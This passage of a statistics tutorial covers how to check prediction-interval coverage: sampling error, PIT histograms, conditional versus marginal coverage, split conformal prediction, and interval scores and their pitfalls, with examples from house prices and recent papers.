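Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance is riskier, because it changes the coverage. If prices follow the mixture, the matched Gaussian's 68 percent interval contains only 53 percent of them, since its limits fall almost exactly on the mixture's two peaks. Its 90 percent interval contains more than 99.9 percent of them.

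*Inverse modelling of a laser-plasma accelerator* (Lenivenko, Beck and colleagues, 2026) uses networks to infer an accelerator's settings from the electron beam it produced. For about two-thirds of 9,846 simulated test beams, the predicted mixture has two competing solutions. Gaussian intervals built from the predictive variance covered 75 and 98 percent at nominal levels of 68 and 95 percent, while intervals based on samples from the same model's mixture covered 70 and 95 percent. The Gaussian figures alone would make a nearly calibrated model look conservative.

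### Intervals from samples

When a model produces only samples of possible outcomes, the analyst can use the samples' quantiles as the limits of an interval. *Toward Principled Generative Data Assimilation of Turbulent Flows from Sparse Observations* (2026), for example, takes the 25th and 75th percentiles for a 50 percent interval. Each sample has to include the noise in the outcome.

A small number of samples makes the intervals too narrow on average, even for a perfect model. If the model is right, the actual outcome is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land in any of the $M+1$ gaps between and beyond the $M$ sorted samples. The range from the lowest to the highest of 19 samples therefore contains the outcome with probability 18/20, or 90 percent. The interpolation that most software uses by default puts the limits further in, and the expected coverage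 becomes about

$$p\,\frac{M-1}{M+1}.$$

With 20 samples, a perfect model's 90 percent intervals cover only about 81 percent of outcomes.

*PathFM* (2026) shows the effect for a model that forecasts time series by sampling possible futures. Over 100 benchmark tasks, going from 32 to 1,024 samples raised the coverage of 80 percent intervals by 4 percentage points, with no change to the model. The formula gives a rise of 4.7 points for a perfect model, so much of the low coverage at 32 samples was probably due to the small number of samples. With 512 samples, the model's 90 percent intervals covered 86.5 percent of outcomes. The formula accounts for only about 0.4 points of this 3.5-point shortfall, and most of the rest is probably due to the model's overconfidence. *PathFM* proposes better sampling to improve coverage further, but this is unlikely to help much at 512 samples.

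### Misses above and below

A central 90 percent interval should have 5 percent of outcomes above it and 5 percent below. Suppose a model's predicted prices are 9,000 dollars too low on average, prices vary around the correct means with a standard deviation of 12,000, and the model predicts a standard deviation of 15,000. Its intervals cover 66.6, 90.2 and 95.5 percent of sales, close to the nominal levels, but 9.6 percent of sales are above the 90 percent interval and only 0.25 percent are below it. A buyer who budgets up to the upper limit would fall short almost twice as often as intended.

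The total is nearly right because the stated standard deviation of 15,000 dollars equals the model's RMSE, $\sqrt{9^2+12^2}$ in thousands. The same standard deviation gives the best NLPD, so rescaling it to improve NLPD would also leave the bias in place.

Counting the misses on each side takes no extra data. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches* (2026) reports the two ends separately because the coverage of the whole interval may not show which end fails. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) also reports them separately. In one of its simulations with normal errors, the benchmark interval covered 89.8 percent of outcomes and each limit held for 94.9 percent, so the misses were evenly divided between the two sides.

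### Why three levels

In the test case with scale factor $k$, an outcome falls inside the interval when the true error is at most $kz_p$ in absolute value, so the expected coverage is $2\Phi(kz_p)-1$. The table gives the expected coverage for two values of $k$ and for a model whose predictive distribution has the right variance but the wrong shape.

| Coverage, percent | 68 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
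| $k=0.8$, normal errors | 57.4 | 81.2 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
| $k=1.25$, normal errors | 78.6 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Correct variance, Student-t errors | 81.7 | 93.5 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

Checking more than one level is useful because the assumed shape of the error distribution can be wrong. If the errors were certain to be normal, the coverage at any one level would determine $k$.

The last row shows this. The errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1, and the model predicts a normal distribution with variance 1. The expected coverage with multiplier $z$ is

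$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan z+\frac{z}{1+z^2}\right).$$

At the 95 percent level, the model's coverage is off by only 0.7 percentage points, and it would usually pass a coverage check on 1,000 test points. But it is still badly wrong about how often small and very large errors occur. Most errors are smaller than it predicts, so the 68 percent interval contains 82 percent of outcomes. Very large errors are more common than it predicts, so the 99 percent interval misses 2.1 percent of outcomes instead of 1 percent. Because the variances match, the excesses of small and large errors offset each other, and the coverage happens to be right near the 96 percent level.

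*Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) found a similar pattern. On simulated data that satisfied the Gaussian process's assumptions, its 90, 95 and 99 percent intervals missed 10.3, 4.9 and 1.0 percent of outcomes. When the assumptions were wrong, the 90 and 95 percent intervals still missed about as many outcomes as intended or fewer, but the 99 percent intervals missed more than double the intended 1 percent.

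Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, treats the insensitivity at 95 percent as an advantage. For Student-t errors with more than three degrees of freedom and the correct variance, he finds that intervals of $\pm1.96$ standard deviations cover within half a percentage point of 95 percent. They can therefore test whether the stated standard deviations are right on average, even when the shape of the error distribution is unknown. He applied the check to 33 datasets of predicted materials properties. He judged 10 of them untestable because of extreme tails or outliers, and 18 of the other 23 passed at 95 percent. At the 67 percent level, the intervals covered too much in all 33 datasets, so a pass at 95 percent is weak evidence that the whole distribution is right.

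Converting each coverage into the scale factor that would produce it if the errors were normal, $\hat k=z_{\hat c}/z_p$, puts all the levels on one scale. If only the width is wrong, $\hat k$ is about the same at every level. For the Student-t errors, it falls from 1.34 at 68 percent to 1.12 at 90 percent, 1.03 at 95 percent and 0.90 at 99 percent.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) reports coverage at enough levels to do this with real data. Its model predicts hydrogen concentrations after a leak, and its 68, 90, 95 and 99 percent intervals covered 94.9, 98.7, 99.0 and 99.3 percent of held-out readings. The corresponding $\hat k$ values are 1.96, 1.51, 1.31 and 1.05. These are rough, because the model's predictive distribution isn't normal, but they fall sharply as the level rises. The paper describes the result as mild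 over-coverage, which understates the problem, since the 50 percent interval contained 88.3 percent of readings. Dividing all the widths by about 2 would correct the 68 percent interval, but it would make the 99 percent interval too narrow. That interval would be about as wide as the present 80 percent interval, which missed 2.6 percent of readings.

### All levels at once

The probability integral transform (PIT) extends the check to every level. For each test case it is the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than the one observed:

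$$u_i=F_i(y_i).$$

If an outcome $Y$ has a continuous distribution function $F$, then its PIT value $F(Y)$ is at most $u$ exactly when $Y$ is at most the $u$ quantile, which happens with probability $u$. The PIT values of a calibrated model are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram should be flat. An overconfident model gives a U shape, because too many outcomes fall in the predicted tails. A conservative model gives a hump in the middle, and a biased one gives a slope.

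A calibration curve plots empirical coverage against the nominal level, and a calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. An outcome falls inside the central interval at level $p$ exactly when

$$v_i=|2u_i-1|\le p,$$

so the height of the curve at $p$ is the share of $v_i$ values that are at most $p$. Valentin calls $v_i$ the folded PIT. For the five houses, in increasing order, the values are 0.13, 0.20, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.95 for model A and 0.38, 0.55, 0.68, 0.87 and 1.00 for model B. The coverage at any level can be read from these lists. At 50 percent, for instance, model A covers four houses and model B covers one.

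Central interval coverage does not distinguish outcomes above the interval from outcomes below it. The model that predicts prices 9,000 dollars too low therefore has a calibration curve close to the diagonal, even though its PIT histogram slopes steeply upwards. Plotting the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile instead shows whether predictions are too high or too low.

Valentin tests a year of daily temperature forecasts using both unfolded and folded PIT values. The unfolded values differed significantly from uniform ($p=0.001$), which he attributes to a small bias. The forecasts passed a test for overconfidence on the folded values, with an allowance of 2 percentage points. He calls this second test effectively insensitive to bias, but that holds only if the intervals are somewhat wider than necessary. With the correct standard deviation, a bias of half a standard deviation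 lowers the coverage of 90 percent intervals to 85.8 percent.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely covers exactly 90 percent of a finite test set. If the test cases are independent, the number of outcomes inside follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and probability $p$, and the standard error of the coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Standard error, percentage points | 68 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
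|---|---|---|---|
| 100 test points | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 test points | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 test points | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With 100 test points, a calibrated model's 90 percent intervals can easily cover anywhere from 84 to 96 percent of the points, which is two binomial standard errors on either side of 90. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches* uses the same standard error formula to plan its simulations, where about 3,600 datasets reduce the standard error near 90 percent coverage to half a percentage point.

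The standard error is smallest at 95 percent, but coverage there can exceed its nominal level by at most 5 percentage points, the least of the three intervals. The next table shows roughly how many independent test points a two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level needs to detect a wrong scale factor four times out of five.

| Points needed | 68 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
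| $k=0.8$ | 157 | 108 | 109 |
| $k=1.25$ | 141 | 156 | 218 |

The 90 and 95 percent levels are better for detecting overconfidence, and the 68 percent level is better for detecting intervals that are too wide. The 68 percent level is also the best of the three for detecting the Student-t errors. With 100 points, the expected excess coverage is 2.9 standard errors at 68 percent, 1.2 at 90 percent and 0.3 at 95 percent.

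### A test and an interval for one observed coverage

*B-ExposNet* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the strength of electromagnetic fields along a drive through Paris. The nominal 95 percent intervals from its Bayesian neural network contained the outcome at 133 of 168 test locations, or 79.2 percent. The intervals from kriging, a Gaussian process method for spatial data, contained it at 155, or 92.3 percent.

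An exact binomial test starts from the number of misses. A calibrated model would miss 8.4 of 168 outcomes on average, and kriging missed 13. The probability of 13 or more is

$$\sum_{j=13}^{168}\binom{168}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,168-j}=0.080.$$

This is the p-value for a test against overconfidence only. Doubling it gives 0.16 for a test against errors in either direction. These results are consistent with kriging's intervals being calibrated. The probability for the network's 35 misses is below one in a trillion.

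A confidence interval, here in the strict sense, shows which true coverages are compatible with the result. The simplest version, $\hat c$ plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, fails near 100 percent. If all 100 of 100 outcomes fall inside, the estimated standard error is zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat c+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

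If 100 out of 100 prediction intervals contain the observed value, the confidence interval for coverage runs from 96.3 to 100 percent. For kriging, it runs from 87.2 to 95.4 percent, which includes the nominal 95 percent, and for the network, it runs from 72.4 to 84.6 percent.

The network's coverage probably falls short because its intervals leave out measurement noise. In their formulas, Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation from the spread of 100 passes through the network and do not add the noise variance in their likelihood. The intervals therefore describe uncertainty about the function rather than about the next measurement, as in the penguin example.

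These calculations apply to a single fitted model. Haußmann and colleagues define coverage over repeated draws of both the training and test data, and retraining the network would give a different true coverage. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) separates the randomness of the data used to set the intervals from the randomness of the test set, and suggests a confidence interval to account for test-set randomness. The calculations are not valid on data used to set the interval widths. Chen and colleagues warn that intervals fitted to reach 90 percent coverage on one dataset have a significant probability of true coverage below 90 percent. If the only adjustment is a common scale factor that just reaches the target, that probability is about one half.

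Very large test sets cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 independent points, the standard error at 90 percent is 0.09 percentage points, so the test would reject a model that covers 89.7 percent, although hardly any user would care about the difference. Valentin proposes choosing a tolerance in advance, typically 1 to 5 percentage points, and rejecting only when the count would be surprising even for a model whose coverage is off by that much.

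### The three checks share their data

An outcome inside the 68 percent interval is also inside the 90 and 95 percent intervals. A few unusually large errors therefore lower the coverage at several levels together. Valentin gives the covariance between the coverages at levels $s$ and $t$ of a calibrated model as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat c(s),\hat c(t))=\frac{\min(s,t)-st}{n}.$$

The resulting correlations in coverage are 0.49 between the 68 and 90 percent levels, 0.33 between 68 and 95, and 0.69 between 90 and 95. Low coverage at both 90 and 95 percent is therefore much weaker evidence of miscalibration than two independent failures would be.

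Running several tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the 5 percent significance level, at least one of three independent tests would reject a calibrated model 14 percent of the time, and the correlations between the coverage tests reduce this only somewhat. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 1.7 percent for each test here, and it is valid even when the tests are correlated. With 100 test points, the corrected tests allow coverage to deviate by about 11, 7 and 5 percentage points at the 68, 90 and 95 percent levels.

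A single test can instead use four groups that don't overlap: outcomes inside the 68 percent interval, between the 68 and 90 percent limits, between the 90 and 95 percent limits, and outside the 95 percent interval. For a calibrated model, these groups contain 68, 22, 5 and 5 percent of outcomes. For the Student-t errors, a typical set of 1,000 outcomes would have 817, 118, 22 and 43. The chi-squared statistic, which adds up $(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2/\text{expected}$, is then 92, far above the 5 percent threshold of 7.8 for four groups. Splitting each group into outcomes above and below the median would let the same test detect bias.

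The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks the whole calibration curve. A model passes at the 5 percent level if its curve stays within about $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ of the diagonal everywhere, which is 13.6 percentage points for 100 test points. Valentin recommends it over Bonferroni because it accounts for the correlation between levels. That is a good reason when there are many levels, but the Bonferroni limits are tighter at each of these three. A band of constant width is especially weak near the ends of the curve, since coverage can exceed 95 percent by at most 5 points. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications* (2021) computes other bands for the distribution of PIT values, which also contain the whole curve with a stated probability.

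### Correlated test points

All of these error bars assume independent test cases. If the average correlation between the hit-or-miss outcomes of two cases is $\rho$, the variance of the coverage is multiplied by $1+(n-1)\rho$, so even a small correlation matters when there are many cases.

The 14,694 test readings in the hydrogen study came from only four experiments. Treating the readings as independent gives a standard error of 0.25 percentage points for coverage at the 90 percent level. If the experiments are of equal size and pairs of readings within an experiment have a correlation of just 0.01, the readings are equivalent to about 390 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

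In the Paris study, each target averages measurements over a square 400 metres wide, and the squares are centred every 50 metres along the route, so neighbouring targets share most of their measurements. The 168 locations span about 8.4 kilometres, which would fit about 21 squares without overlap. With 21 independent cases, the standard error of the 95 percent interval's coverage is 4.8 points. The network's shortfall of 15.8 points is still more than three standard errors, so the network is probably overconfident, but the evidence is far weaker than a probability of one in a trillion implies.

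Test outcomes can also all depend on the same unknown quantity. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, uses an example that could describe a year of house sales. An unknown shift $\theta$ affects the whole market and has a standard normal distribution, and each price varies around $\theta$ with variance 1. The correct predictive distribution for one sale has mean 0 and variance 2. Its 90 percent interval, $\pm2.33$, has the right coverage on average over many possible years. But the test sales all come from one year, so they share one $\theta$, and as their number grows the coverage approaches 98 percent if $\theta=0$ and 63 percent if $\theta=2$. *Optimal compromise between incompatible conditional probability distributions* (2017) makes the same point about Gaussian processes. The coverage of 95 percent intervals on one realised function need not be 95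 percent, even if the predictive distribution is perfectly accurate.

Gopal goes too far in concluding that coverage and calibration error are almost always wrong for models that include uncertainty about their parameters. If the shared variance is 1 percent of the noise variance, coverage of the 90 percent interval stays between 89.5 and 90.2 percent for any shift within two of its standard deviations. When coverage is 63 percent, users of the intervals in that year face a 37 percent miss rate, even if it doesn't prove that the model was unreasonable beforehand.

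His proposed method, a posterior predictive check, also gives suitable error bars for the coverage. The analyst draws one set of parameter values from the posterior, uses it to simulate outcomes for the entire test set, and computes the coverage of the model's intervals. Repeating this many times shows how much coverage should vary if the model is right, including the variation due to parameter uncertainty shared across test points.

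### Repeated data splits

Papers often report the average coverage over several runs with a standard error. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024), for example, gives means and standard errors over ten runs. If the runs use different random splits of one dataset, their test sets overlap, and the standard error computed from the spread between runs is too small.

*Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) uses ten random splits of 17,379 hours of data, each with 4,879 hours for testing, so any two test sets share about 28 percent of their hours. Suppose that an hour inside its 90 percent interval in one split is inside in every split, which is roughly true if the fitted models are similar. The coverage measured on one split then has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. Averaging over ten independent test sets would reduce this to 0.14, but with the overlap it falls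 only to 0.26. The usual calculation from the spread between splits would give about 0.12, less than half the correct figure, because the shared hours make the ten results more alike. With more splits, this estimate would shrink towards zero, but the true standard error could not fall below 0.23 points, the value for 17,379 independent hours. Correlation between neighbouring hours would raise it further.

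## What correct overall coverage leaves unchecked

A model can have correct coverage and still ignore its inputs. Suppose past sale prices are roughly normal, with a mean of $150,000 and a standard deviation of $40,000. One model gives every house the same 90 percent interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past prices, or about $84,000 to $216,000. As long as the market stays the same, about 90 percent of new sales will fall inside. The same method works at every other level, so the model's calibration curve also follows the diagonal. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung et al., 2021) describes such predictions as calibrated on average but hardly useful.

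The climatological forecaster from the earlier weather example is a model of this kind. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days and found that its 90 percent intervals covered 90.7 percent of outcomes, while the ideal forecaster's covered 90.0 percent. Coverage therefore gives no reason to prefer the ideal forecaster's narrower intervals.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. This means comparing sharpness only among calibrated forecasters, so narrow intervals are not an advantage if they cover too few outcomes.

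They apply the principle to 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the Oregon-Washington border. The persistence method takes the latest wind speed and adds the spread of its 19 most recent errors. The autoregressive method fits a standard time-series model to the site's own measurements. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from two nearby weather towers and fits a separate model for each wind regime.

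| Method | Coverage of 90 percent intervals | Mean width (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The regime-switching method ranks last on coverage alone, but its shortfall is small and easy to correct. If the errors are roughly normal, widening its intervals by about 5 percent would bring coverage to 90 percent and still leave them 15 percent narrower than the autoregressive intervals.

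### Two groups, one interval

Ignoring the inputs entirely is an extreme case. A model can also predict every mean correctly and ignore only how the noise varies. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with standard deviation 3. The model gives every case an interval of 3.85 on either side of the mean. Its coverage is

$$\tfrac12\left[2\Phi(3.85)-1\right]+\tfrac12\left[2\Phi(3.85/3)-1\right]=\tfrac12(0.9999)+\tfrac12(0.801)=0.900.$$

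Overall coverage exactly matches the stated level. In the easy group, the intervals cover nearly every outcome and are more than twice as wide as necessary. In the hard group, one outcome in five falls outside its interval.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, separate the different things that "90 percent coverage" could mean here. Let $C(X)$ be the interval for input $X$, and let $1-\alpha$ be the nominal level. Marginal coverage is an average over all inputs:

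$$P\left(Y\in C(X)\right)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Group coverage requires the same within each of several groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$ chosen in advance:

$$P\left(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G_k\right)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every } k.$$

Conditional coverage requires it at every single input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero:

$$P\left(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\right)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Their example is a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. With 95 percent marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95 percent.

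Correct marginal coverage still limits the miss rate in large groups. If a group makes up a share $s$ of all cases, its miss rate can't exceed $\alpha/s$, because a higher rate would push the overall miss rate above $\alpha$. With 90 percent intervals, the limit is 20 percent for a group containing half of all cases, so the hard group above already has about the worst coverage possible for its size. For a group containing a tenth of all cases, the limit is 100 percent, so marginal coverage gives no guarantee for that group.

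### Checking coverage in bins and groups

The check repeats the coverage calculation on parts of the test set. It sorts the test cases by predicted standard deviation, divides them into bins of equal size, and computes coverage in each bin. It then computes coverage for groups defined by the inputs, such as district, season or age.

Binning forecasts by predicted spread can reveal errors that overall coverage misses. Gneiting and colleagues simulate an example, which they credit to Hamill, where the true standard deviation is always 1. Each day, the forecaster issues one of three forecasts with equal probability: a mean half a unit too high with the correct standard deviation, a mean half a unit too low with the correct standard deviation, or the correct mean with a standard deviation of 1.3. Every forecast is wrong, yet the PIT histogram looks flat and the 90 percent intervals covered 89.5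 percent of outcomes. Expected coverage is 96.8 percent for the wide forecasts and 85.8 percent for the narrow ones.

In the two-group example, sorting cases by predicted spread would find nothing, because the model predicts the same spread for every case. Only splitting the cases by input shows the problem. Predicted spread is therefore a good variable to sort by, but never sufficient on its own. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), from a European metrology project, bins cases by both spread and input. It compares eight methods on signals from optical pulse sensors, for tasks that include predicting blood pressure, and concludes that the binned checks gave practical insights that measures over the whole test set could not. Which method looked best also depended on the scale at which the researchers assessed reliability.

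To test conditional coverage, the bins must not depend on the outcome. In the weather example, the ideal forecaster's 90 percent intervals contain the outcome on only 58 percent of the days when it is 3. Choosing days by that outcome selects for unusually large errors, and nobody could have picked out those days beforehand.

Splitting the test set makes each coverage estimate less precise. Dividing 1,000 independent test cases into ten bins of 100 raises the standard error of coverage at the 90 percent level from 0.9 to 3 percentage points. The hard group's 10-point shortfall would still stand out, but a 3-point shortfall would not.

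*Feature-stratified coverage*, one of the measures reviewed in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), is the coverage of the worst group, which tends to be low by chance. If a model is perfectly calibrated in each of 20 groups of 50 cases, its worst group will show about 81 or 82 percent coverage on average, so an observed minimum of 82 percent is no evidence against the model. According to the review, the power of all such group-based checks depends strongly on the choice of groups and on having enough data in each. The review also covers measures that avoid groups, such as the correlation between interval width and whether the outcome fell inside, but a low correlation doesn't prove conditional coverage. In the two-group example, all intervals have the same width, so width can't correlate with anything.

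### Split conformal prediction

Marginal coverage is so undemanding that a simple procedure can guarantee it for any model, however bad. Split conformal prediction takes four steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts and fit the model $\hat\mu$ on one part only.
2. On the other part, the calibration set of $n$ cases, compute the absolute errors $|y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)|$.
3. Sort these errors and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. If $k$ exceeds $n$, set $\hat q=\infty$.
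4. For each new input $x$, report the interval $\hat\mu(x)\pm\hat q$.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90 percent level, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest calibration error. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and test cases carries no information. It does not require normal errors, a large sample or a sensible model. Under exchangeability, the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list of all errors. It is among the 90 smallest, which puts the outcome inside the interval, with probability 90 percent, or slightly more if errors can tie.

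The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as test cases. With 99 calibration cases, true coverage varies around 90 percent from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point. The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases come from a different distribution, because they are then not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

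*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Gaussian Process Surrogates, Jaber et al. (2025)*, an example from the MAPIE software library for prediction intervals, shows how much conformal methods can improve coverage. A Gaussian process learns a function with a sudden jump from only 10 points. Its own 90 percent intervals cover 33.3 percent of 90 test points. A conformal version covers 90.0 percent, and a version that first divides each error by the predicted standard deviation covers 95.6 percent. Because there is so little data, the example uses the jackknife+, which leaves out one training point at a time instead of setting aside a calibration set. Its general guarantee is weaker, at 80 percent coverage for a 90 percent interval, and both versions exceed it here.

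In the two-group example, the basic procedure would give a $\hat q$ of about 3.85, and therefore the same intervals that cover too few cases in the hard group. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation before sorting, then multiplying $\hat q$ by the predicted standard deviation of each new case, would fix this if the model's standard deviations were in the right ratio, here 1 to 3. Conformal prediction then corrects the overall scale of the intervals, but their relative widths still depend on the model.

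### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A guarantee that holds at each input, called conditional coverage, would be better, but Barber and colleagues restate a proof by earlier researchers that no useful method can provide it for every possible distribution of the data. Any method that did would produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except at exact values that occur with positive probability, where data can accumulate.

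Suppose a method guarantees 90 percent coverage of house prices at a floor area of exactly 83.217 square metres, whatever the distribution. The training data almost certainly contain no house of exactly that size, so they cannot rule out that prices jump to any level there and return to normal at slightly different sizes. To guarantee coverage, the interval must therefore include every possible price. Random intervals do not solve this problem. An interval that contains every number with probability 90 percent, and is empty otherwise, has 90 percent coverage at every input but is useless.

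A natural compromise is to require coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. Marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$ is enough to guarantee this, because even if every miss fell in one such subgroup, its miss rate would be at most $\alpha$. For 95 percent coverage in every tenth of the population, this means issuing 99.5 percent intervals to everyone. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can achieve a meaningfully shorter expected length.

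Coverage can be guaranteed within each of a modest number of groups fixed beforehand. The simplest way is to partition the data into these groups and run split conformal prediction separately in each. This requires at least 19 calibration cases per group for a finite 95 percent interval, and many more for a stable one. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites several other relaxations of strict conditional coverage.

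Conditional coverage cannot be guaranteed from a finite sample without assumptions. A model with the right standard deviation for every case does have it, and under smoothness assumptions some methods approach it as data accumulate. Testing is similarly limited, since Chung and colleagues note that calibration at individual inputs is typically unverifiable without assumptions.

### Mean width and the interval score

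A few lines of code can give any model correct marginal coverage, so telling good models from bad ones depends largely on interval width, and mean width is the obvious measure. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (Xiao, 2026) compares 95 percent intervals for the heating load of simulated buildings. A Bayesian model built from fuzzy rules had 94.0 percent coverage and a mean width of 8.16, while a Gaussian process had 93.1 percent coverage and a mean width of 1.75. Each mean width is roughly four times the model's own RMSE, so the Gaussian process has narrower intervals because it predicts more accurately.

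On real electricity meters, Xiao found that the 90 percent intervals of a fuzzy-rule model covered 98.0 percent of readings with a mean width of 116, while conformal intervals around a linear model covered 90.1 percent with a mean width of 31. Accuracy can't explain this difference, since the RMSEs were 29.1 and 30.5. The conformal intervals look far better on these overall figures, which don't show whether coverage holds within each group of sites. In a separate test on held-out sites, the fuzzy-rule model's RMSE ranged from 10 to 77 between groups. With differences that large, 90.1 percent overall coverage could easily hide lower coverage in a group that is hard to predict.

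Mean width can also pick the wrong model outright. For the five houses from earlier, models A and B have equal coverage at the 90 percent level, but model B's intervals are a third as wide. Coverage and mean width together therefore favour model B, although its interval missed the price of house 5 by much more. The interval score, which goes back to work by Winkler in 1972, adds the size of the misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ at nominal level $1-\alpha$, it is

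$$S_\alpha(l,u;y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

A lower score is better. At the 90 percent level, $2/\alpha$ is 20, so each dollar by which a price misses the interval adds as much to the score as 20 dollars of width. On house 5, model A's interval reaches 19.74 thousand dollars above the predicted mean, and the price is 24 thousand above the mean. The miss of 4.26 thousand adds 85.2 to the score for that house, or 17.0 to the average over the five houses.

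| Thousands of dollars | Model A | Model B | Quantiles of past prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses inside | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean width | 39.5 | 13.2 | 131.6 |
| Average penalty for misses | 17.0 | 69.7 | 0 |
| Interval score | 56.5 | 82.8 | 131.6 |

The model that ignores its inputs has the highest coverage and the worst score.

The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper. Raising the upper limit by a small amount always adds that amount to the score through the interval's width, and subtracts $2/\alpha$ times that amount whenever the outcome lies above the limit. On average, the two changes cancel when the probability of an outcome above the limit is $\alpha/2$. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best interval at each input runs between the true central quantiles for that input.

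That last property matters in the two-group example. The table also includes two other sets of intervals with 90 percent marginal coverage. One has the correct width in each group, and the other has the smallest mean width possible for symmetric intervals with that coverage.

| | One width for all | Correct in each group | Smallest mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, easy and hard | 7.70 and 7.70 | 3.29 and 9.87 | 4.09 and 8.45 |
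| Coverage, easy and hard | 99.99% and 80.1% | 90% and 90% | 95.9% and 84.1% |
| Mean width | 7.70 | 6.58 | 6.27 |
| Expected interval score | 10.53 | 8.25 | 8.58 |

Minimising mean width at a fixed overall coverage shifts misses from the low-noise group to the high-noise group, because raising coverage by a percentage point takes less extra width where the noise is small. Intervals with the correct coverage in both groups get a better interval score.

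The same thing can happen with whole distributions, so maximizing sharpness subject to calibration is safe only if the calibration requirement is strict enough. Applied to these groups, a construction from Gneiting and colleagues gives forecasts with variances of 2 and 6, where the true variances are 1 and 9. Over both groups together, the forecasts are calibrated at every level, yet they are sharper than the true distributions, with an average variance of 4 rather than 5. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that the principle leads to the ideal forecast if calibration must also hold in many subsequences of the cases.

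A good interval score doesn't guarantee correct coverage either, since like NLPD it mixes calibration with accuracy. The earlier model D, whose 90 percent intervals cover only 73 percent of outcomes, has a better expected interval score (59.5 thousand dollars) than the calibrated but less accurate model C (82.5 thousand). Coverage therefore still has to be reported alongside the score. Xiao reports coverage, mean width and a weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at several levels. For the heating loads, the weighted interval score was 0.94 for the fuzzy-rule model and 0.21 for the Gaussian process.

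### Coverage-width criteria and how to game them

Some researchers instead combine coverage and mean width in a formula of their own. The best-known is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). With mean width $\bar w$, nominal level $1-\alpha$ and empirical coverage $\hat c$, it is

$$\text{CWC}=\bar w\left(1+\mathbf{1}\{\hat c<1-\alpha\}\,e^{\eta(1-\alpha-\hat c)}\right),$$

where the user chooses $\eta>0$ and lower is better. Only undercoverage brings a penalty. Once coverage reaches the nominal level, the criterion is simply the mean width.

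The formula has an abrupt step at that point. If 900 of 1,000 outcomes fall inside a model's 90 percent intervals, the factor in brackets is 1, but if 899 do, it is slightly above 2. Sampling error alone would put a perfectly calibrated model below 900 nearly half the time. The product form also has the flaw that intervals of zero width score zero, the best possible value, whatever their coverage. This is a problem when the criterion is used as a training loss, as it is in an approach that *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (2024) describes for neural networks.

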